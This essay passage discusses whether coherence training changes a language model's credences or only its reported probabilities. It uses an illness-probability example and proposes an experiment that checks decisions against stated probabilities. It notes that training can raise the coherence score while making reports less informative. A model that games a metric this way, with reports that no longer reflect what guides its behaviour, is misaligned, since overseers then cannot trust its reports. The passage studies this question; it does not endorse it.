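Training can raise or lower coherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same clear question repeatedly. Models that researchers had fine-tuned narrowly to study some unusual behaviour often did, for instance by taking incompatible positions on AI safety. A developer who trains a model to give coherent answers can't tell from the improved score whether the model has revised its credences or learned to report numbers that add up, because the score tests the credences and the reporting jointly.

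Suppose a model's treatment decisions fit a credence of 0.6 that a patient is ill, but it states 0.8 for "ill" and 0.5 for "not ill". Training could move these answers to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.9 and 0.1. Either pair removes the penalty, but 0.9 and 0.1 fit the decisions worse than the original answers did. Dragonevskiy's training carried over to new wordings and to transitivity, which suggests that his model learned more than to make the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. But he measured only answers to questions, so his results don't show whether any decisions would have changed.

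On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a coherence penalty can't turn a model's internal states into beliefs, because it doesn't reward truth. It could make existing beliefs more coherent, and an experiment could check this by eliciting probabilities and decisions in separate sessions before and after training. If the decisions change along with the probabilities, the training has changed whatever guides the model's behaviour. If the decisions stay the same and the new probabilities predict them better than the old ones did, the model has become better at reporting its old beliefs. If the new probabilities predict those unchanged decisions worse, the training has improved the coherence score but made the reports less informative.
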